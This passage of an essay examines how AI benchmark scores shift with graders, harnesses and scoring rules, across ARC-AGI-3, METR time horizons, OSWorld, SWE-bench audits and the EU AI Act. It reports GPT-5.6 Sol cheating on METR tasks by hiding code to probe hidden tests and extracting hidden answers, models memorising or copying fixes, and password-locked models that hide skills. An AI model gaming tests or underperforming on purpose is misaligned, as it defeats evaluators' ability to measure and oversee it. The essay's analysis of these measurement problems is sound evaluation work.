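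Most of the papers reported a score for the base model well below the one in its developers' official release or in standardised evaluations. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the base model did in a proper test. Chandak and colleagues argue that testers could get the same improvements without training by using the right format, a better extractor, the recommended temperature and a few solved examples. In their view, these changes only correct the test and don't bring out a hidden ability.

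Results from Du and colleagues show how much the choice of baseline can matter:

| Condition | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, question only | 39.6% | 36.0% |
| Base model, with solved examples | 74.8% | 45.2% |
| Trained model, question only | 76.0% | 61.4% |
| Trained model, with solved examples | 73.2% | 45.0% |

On GSM8K, reinforcement learning appears to add 36 points when the base model's prompt contains only the question, but about 1 point when the prompt also includes solved examples. On MATH-500, adding solved examples reduces the gain from 25 points to 16. Formatting may not explain all of these reductions, because solved examples can also prompt a model to reason in steps.

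A 2025 re-evaluation of mathematical reasoning tests, which Lyu cites, found that scores also depended on sampling settings, prompt format, random seeds, and even the hardware and software that ran the test. Scores are noisier on small tests. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. A model that solves 30% of such questions has a standard error of about 8 points if it attempts each one once, so a gain of 5 points on one run could easily be chance.

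### Training every model before the test

A tester can give every model the same short training in the task instead of searching for a fair prompt. Wang and Heckel (2026) did this with two stages of reinforcement learning in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*. The model first trained on a single question with a known answer, which taught it the format. It then trained on the test questions without their answers. It wrote 32 responses to each question, and those that gave the most common answer were rewarded.

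They applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to a range of models that other groups had fine-tuned from it. The published scores put the fine-tuned models an average of 27 points above the base model. After every model had received the extra training, that difference nearly vanished. A smaller Llama comparison gives the details:

| Test | Base model, published | Fine-tuned model, published | Base model, after extra training | Fine-tuned model, after extra training |
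|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 0.6% | 50.0% | 40.5% | 46.3% |
| OlympiadBench | 0.1% | 14.7% | 9.6% | 12.5% |

The gap on MATH500 fell from 49.4 points to under 6. If a model can reach 40% after so little help, a score of 0.6% is almost useless as a measure of its mathematical ability. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, however, kept their lead over the base model, which agrees with what Yue and colleagues found for distillation.

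Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. Their experiment supports a slightly different conclusion, because it changes the models and not just the grader. The extra training is a form of reinforcement learning, and rewarding the majority answer can make both a model's reasoning and its format more reliable. If it gives the base model the same improvement the fine-tuned models had already received, the gap will close whether that improvement was in format or in reasoning. The result shows that the gains were easy to reproduce from the base model, which is evidence about where they came from, but they could still have been real.

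To check whether the models had simply adapted to the test questions they were trained on, the researchers trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half. Accuracy was almost the same on both halves. The published scores came from the original papers, which used their own settings, so part of the change in the gap may come from the new evaluation.

The first stage was essential on less familiar material. In a test of medical diagnosis, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses when trained by majority vote alone. Because nearly all the responses agreed, nearly all of them earned the reward. With both stages, a small Gemma model's score rose from 21.9%, worse than guessing, to 42.3%.

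### Whether a usable answer is part of the ability

A defender of the strict score can reply that a correct answer is worth little if nobody can use it. If a program reads the model's output and passes the number to another program, an unboxed 57 causes the same failure as a wrong number. On this view, the model becomes more capable when it learns to use the box, and a lenient grader does not measure that improvement.

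For that program, the reply is right. Following a requested format is also a real skill, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that it can take more information to bring out than school mathematics. But the RLVR models had learned to put their answers in boxes out of habit, which helped under one grader and hurt under another. In 14 of 25 comparisons that Lyu graded with an extractor looking for a line beginning "Answer:", they scored exactly zero because of the boxes. Neither prompt had asked for such a line, so the low scores don't show a failure to follow requests.

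To test the skill fairly, evaluators would request several formats, including some that training never rewarded. Chang and colleagues (2026), whom Lyu cites, argue in *Learned reporting preferences in RLVR can conflict with the current request* that a habit from training can interfere with following a user's request. A trained model has improved at following instructions if it follows new formats better than its base model does, but not if it improves only with the boxed format.

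Even then, describing the improvement as better science or mathematics would be a mistake, though people usually interpret a higher score on ARC-Challenge or MATH-500 that way. Reporting the strict and lenient scores together mostly prevents this mistake and takes little extra work, because both scores come from the same outputs.

Some failures involve both format and content. Under one prompt that Lyu tried, the common extractor found no stated answer in 45% of the outputs of the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When it did find one, the base model and its RLVR version were about equally accurate, at 55.8% and 56.7%. Most of the trained model's gain came from stating an answer more often. Readers can learn the answer from "the answer is B" as well as from a boxed B, so rejecting it for lacking a box is the grader's fault. But they can't learn the answer from several pages that never settle on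 an option, even if the correct letter appears somewhere in them.

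## Benchmark scores of deployed systems when the test setup changes

Lyu and the other researchers who regraded answers changed only how a program read the text. Tests of the newest systems involve more choices, because a model may take hundreds of actions before a grader looks at the result, and the harness controls what the model can remember between them. As a result, some systems released in 2026 have two or three very different scores on the same test.

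### Memory between moves

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize, the foundation behind it, first tried the games on about 500 members of the public. Scores depend on how many actions a model takes compared with the median person who completed the level, so a model loses marks for finishing a level inefficiently.

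In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two sets of scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists them by reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
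| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and summarises conversations that grow too long, which is called compaction.

OpenAI had argued for these two settings in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), after investigating why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so badly on the games. OpenAI found that the official harness threw away the model's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time, and that it dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. With both settings switched on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimated from the official logs that the average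 human tester scored 48% on those games.

Neither setting contains any information about a game, so the extra points must come from things the model had worked out for itself and could now keep. This is good evidence that the standard score understates what Astra can do with a normal memory. Which setting matters more is less clear, because both organisations published results only for the two together. With reasoning effort set to "none", there should be little private reasoning to keep, yet the adapter still raised the score by 61 points, so the handling of long histories may account for most of the gain at that setting.

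ARC Prize stands by the standard harness because it wants to compare models from different companies through the same minimal interface, and because it believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games by deciding for itself what to write down. OpenAI replies that a test should use the settings people get in OpenAI's products. The standard harness is better for someone who wants to know how well a model manages its own notes, and the adapter is better for someone who plans to use Astra through OpenAI's software. ARC Prize now reports results from both.

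Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists Astra's 99.9%, from a harness identified in a footnote, beside standard-harness scores of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. Astra leads Sol by 92 points in the table but by 55 when both use the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's launch coverage repeated the mixed comparison without the caveat.

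Other companies' models may have been held back in the same way. Strands Agents, which makes a harness, reports a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5. This is the vendor's own figure and can't be compared with the official 30.2% without an independent run on the same games.

A harness can also add abilities that have little to do with memory. ARC Prize tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra built a navigation program, then added separate programs for combat and for moving patrols. ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no code interpreter. The result in this case depends on where the tester draws Harding and Sharadin's line between a model and its background conditions.

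Programming tests involve the same choice. The Center for AI Safety runs every model in the same plain command-line harness for fairness, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. A single tester's harness can also change over time. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that Epoch significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026, so the upgrade may explain part of any rise in scores around that date.

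### Runs in which the model cheats

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, describes a model's ability at software tasks by its time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) published three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol that differ only in how they treat cheating:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
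|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR uses "cheating" to mean exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had run in the same harness.

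The estimates differ so much partly because of how METR calculates them. It fits a curve in which the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), fall by a constant amount each time the task length doubles. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks and 55% of eight-hour tasks. The curve then crosses 50% at about 10 hours. If the tester counts some cheating runs as successes and the eight-hour figure rises to 75%, the curve is flatter and doesn't cross 50% until 64 hours. Different results on a few long tasks can therefore change the estimate greatly, often making it longer than any task in the test. The longest tasks take people about a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

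METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure, which puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The rule makes sense for measuring how often the model does the work as instructed. But cheating in a run doesn't show that Sol couldn't have found the answer without cheating, so the rule may understate its ability.

Harding and Sharadin's analysis supports the middle row, since a model that copies a hidden answer isn't trying to do the task. But discarding those runs left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours.

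Counting cheating as success also measures skill at things like finding a hidden test suite, which is different from the ability to write the software the task asked for. Anyone who worries about models getting around restrictions would want to know about that skill. METR adds that the prompts in its harness and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the size of the gap between the three estimates isn't a fixed property of Sol.

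METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR writes that the review changed none of its conclusions.

### Finished tasks and partial credit

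*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab and collaborators, contains computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the model files an expense claim by collecting receipts from email and a bank account, while a new message changes what it has to claim. A program checks the final state of the computer against an average of 27 checkpoints per task.

If s_i is the share of credit a model earns on task i, between 0 and 1, and there are N tasks, the two published scores are

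Partial = 100 Σ_i s_i / N and Binary = 100 Σ_i 1{s_i = 1} / N,

as *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that improve by exploring, writes them. The term 1{s_i = 1} equals 1 if the model earned full credit and 0 otherwise.

| Model | Binary | Partial |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, several actions per step | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, several actions per step | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5, several actions per step | 13.0% | 49.5% |
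| Claude Sonnet 4.6, one action per step | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Kimi 2.6, one action per step | 4.6% | 22.1% |

GPT-5.5 scores slightly higher than Opus 4.7 on partial credit but completes clearly fewer tasks. The benchmark's developers added partial credit because a binary score gives the same zero to an agent that does nothing and one that fails only the last check. They kept binary completion as the main measure because an expense claim with one wrong amount may be useless to the person who has to submit it.

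The two scores here give different information, unlike exact match and per-token accuracy in the ten-token example. If Opus 4.8 passed each of 27 checkpoints independently 54.8% of the time, it would almost never finish a task. It finishes a fifth of them, so the checkpoints it passes must be concentrated in certain tasks. Its average credit on unfinished tasks works out to about 43%, compared with 42% for GPT-5.5, so most of its lead in partial credit comes from finishing more tasks. This agrees with the developers' view that Claude's real advantage is turning progress into completed work.

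Organisations differ in which score they report. Epoch AI charts the binary score and keeps the partial score in its data export, while Snorkel AI's *Computer Use*, a public leaderboard page, defines both. OpenAI's launch table for Astra gives only the partial score, 72.6%. Comparing that with the binary score of 20.6% for Opus 4.8 would mix two scoring rules and two sets of tasks, because OpenAI used a later release of the benchmark and only the tasks that work offline. On that set, OpenAI's table gives the newer Claude Opus 5 a partial score of 70.2%. The tracker Steel.dev lists partial scores above 75%, but its best binary score is 32.0%, and it warns that mixing releases is the main mistake to avoid.

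Small scoring conventions also affect the totals. In the *RSIAgent* experiments, one of 82 offline tasks had no valid score because its setup failed, and the researchers counted it as zero. That could lower a score by up to 1.2 points for a reason unrelated to the agent.

### Audits of tasks and graders

These disputes are about which rule to use. Testers have sometimes checked whether graders follow the rule they were assumed to follow, and the graders have done poorly.

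In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a bug report from an open-source project, and its fix is accepted if it passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI created this 500-problem version in 2024, after engineers had removed problems they judged unfair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

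In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One set of tests imports a function named `get_annotation`, which isn't in the bug report, so a working fix with a different function name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the problem description. One problem gives the model a report of a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests come from a change that fixed three bugs.

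These flaws make scores too low, but the auditors also found evidence that models had memorized parts of some tasks, which makes scores too high. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem didn't explicitly specify, and in its reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of the software had introduced it. When OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, each could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the problem for some tasks.

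The same score can therefore mean different things for different models. In *Measuring the Ruler*, Schmon argues that a benchmark supports a claim about a capability only if someone has validated it for the system being tested, because systems differ in their training data. A solved problem would be decent evidence of programming skill in a model that had never seen these repositories, but it may be evidence of memory in a model that can recite the fix.

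OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for review. Software agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 tasks broken (27.4%), while human engineers found 249 (34.1%). Some tests also accepted incomplete fixes. This was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the tasks, more than twice the share that the agents found.

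The best pass rate on these tasks had reached 80.3%. If the engineers were right, only 482 tasks were sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 of the broken ones. The tests could have been weak, or the model could have guessed an unstated requirement or found the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied fixes from the projects' commit histories.

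METR asked maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified to review AI-written patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, and they would have rejected roughly half. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, so scores on the old and new versions are not directly comparable.

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, checked 150 runs from five benchmarks that the official graders had marked as failures. Two language models read each run, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed. They found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 runs, the agent had completed the task and the grader missed it. In seven more, the task was impossible or the environment was broken; one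 task, for example, was to report the battery percentage on a virtual machine with no battery data.

The error rate ranged from zero in 24 runs on WorkArena, which checks business records, to about 22% on WebArena and AssistantBench. If 10.7% of every agent's recorded failures were actually successes, correcting them would raise a score of 20% to 28.6% and a score of 60% to 64.3%, narrowing the gap from 40 points to about 36. But Dong and colleagues looked only at failures and did not measure how many recorded successes were wrong, so their figures are not enough to correct a published score.

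All these auditors relied on a standard outside the grader, such as whether the software works or whether the agent did what the user asked. This kind of check is hard to reconcile with the strong measurement account, but the weak account requires it.

### Scores that agree across tests

Across a wide range of models, those that score high on one test tend to score high on others. Ryan Burnell and colleagues compared 29 language models on 27 tasks in 2023 and found that three statistical factors accounted for most of the variation in scores. If scores reflected only the rules of individual graders, a high score on one test would do little to predict the score on another.

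The agreement is weaker among the strongest current models. OpenAI lists six models' scores on two programming tests, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and DeepSWE. Gemini 3.8 Flash ranks last on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 19.1%, and second on DeepSWE, with 73.8%. The rank correlation between the tests is only 0.03, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Six models is a very small sample, and the DeepSWE scores lie within 7 points of each other, so their order could be partly noise. Correlations also usually fall when the models compared are about equally good. Still, a general factor that separates weak models from strong ones may not help much in choosing between two strong ones.

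Predicting a model's answers to new questions is a harder test than finding correlations. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Lexin Zhou and colleagues rated questions from 63 tasks on 18 scales of what they demand, such as reasoning or specialist knowledge. They used the results of 15 language models to work out how each model's chance of success depends on these demands. They could then predict which new questions a model would answer correctly, including questions from tasks and benchmarks left out of the fitting. For those tasks and benchmarks, the demand ratings gave better predictions than methods that used the question text directly.

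This is strong evidence that scores are informative beyond their own test. Cronbach and Meehl would also have wanted this kind of evidence, because a measurement is more trustworthy when it predicts results it wasn't built from.

A latent factor that statisticians infer from models' scores doesn't show that models have abilities they fail to express, since those are abilities that the scores miss. People who use the word "latent" sometimes confuse the two. A password-locked model from the experiments of Greenblatt and colleagues would do badly on every test of its locked skills, so a statistical model would give it a low ability estimate and accurately predict its failures until someone typed the password.

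A common factor can come partly from the graders. Suppose a base model knows the answers to 60% of the questions on each of eight tests but puts only half of its answers in a box. With graders that count only boxed answers, it scores about 30% on all eight. These scores agree with one another and would predict its score on a ninth test with the same kind of grader. To rule this out, a researcher would need tests with different answer formats and harnesses.

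### Stable rankings and falling scores

In *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, Paul accepts that benchmarks rank models consistently but denies that this supports claims about capability. A ranking needs only reliability, meaning that repeating the test would give much the same order. A claim about capability needs the result to hold for kinds of questions that the benchmark doesn't include. Paul predicts that rankings will survive when someone rewords the questions, but that scores will collapse when a new test changes their structure.

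On 264,761 paraphrased questions, the ranking of models had a Kendall's τ above 0.9 with the original ranking. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so more than 95% of pairs kept their order if there were no ties. Jo and Wilson found that rewording could reverse the order of two models, but they compared small models on single tasks, and large gaps between models are harder to reverse.

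When a test's structure changes, scores can fall. Paul cites a drop from 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 to 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3, and from 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified to 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro. Both drops are hard to interpret. ARC-AGI-3 replaced fixed puzzles with interactive games, so it tests exploration and planning that ARC-AGI-2 didn't require. The two ARC figures also seem to belong to different models. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have since risen, and Astra scores 62.7% on it even with the standard harness, compared with 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2.

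The programming scores are affected by the faults that OpenAI's audits found in the tests. If the 82 flawed problems in SWE-bench Verified were impossible to pass honestly and all the others were sound, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. A model that scored 93.9% must then have passed about 50 of the 82, perhaps from memory or by guessing well. Some of the fall to 77.8% could therefore come from an inflated starting score, and some from the different faults of the newer test.

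Paul reports that the programming rankings held on SWE-bench Pro, which fits poorly with the paper's title. If models keep their order on a test with new problems and more programming languages, the first test probably measured something the second also requires. The scores themselves do not carry over, so a score of 93.9% is much better evidence of how a model compares with others at fixing bugs than of the share of bugs it can fix.

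Models with equal scores can also differ. Paul describes two models that both score 100% but differ about fortyfold in sensitivity to paraphrasing. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) compares models using only questions they answer correctly, so a grader that checks only the final answer would treat all the responses as the same. Judging the responses in pairs still predicted ability better than a baseline, though the advantage was smaller when the researchers used only questions that more of the models had solved.

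### Capability in European law

The European Union's AI Act in effect uses more than one definition of capability. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that have "high-impact capabilities". Article 3 defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Article 51 requires an assessment with appropriate technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks.

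The word "recorded" fits the measurement account, because it ties the threshold to what someone has observed. But the definition doesn't name a harness or a grader. If a regulator included ARC-AGI-3 among the benchmarks, the record for Astra could be 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the test setup. A rival model that scored 80% would exceed the first figure but not the second.

The Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. This rule doesn't depend on test scores, so it would still cover a model above the threshold that showed its abilities only when given a password, or one that had only been run in a poor harness. Training compute is a crude proxy for capability, but it helps regulators account for abilities that nobody has yet recorded.

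The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to the latent-capacity account. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those who sign its safety and security chapter commit to state-of-the-art elicitation when they evaluate a model for serious risks. For example, they can prompt or fine-tune the model, or change its tools, scaffolding or computing time. The elicitation should at least match what relevant malicious users could realistically manage, and how the developers expect people to use the model. Developers also have to guard against a model that underperforms on purpose.

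Under these commitments, a low score in a minimal harness is not enough to show that a model is safe. For Astra, the adapter result would be more relevant because it is closer to how customers use the model. The reference to malicious users also specifies whose budget counts, which Li and Liu's idea of accessible support leaves open.

Better elicitation doesn't settle how to score a model's runs. Even with the best tools and prompts available, a developer testing GPT-5.6 Sol would have to decide how to treat runs in which it takes the answer instead of solving the task. Depending on that decision, two evaluators who both followed the code could report time horizons of 11 hours and 71 hours for the same model.
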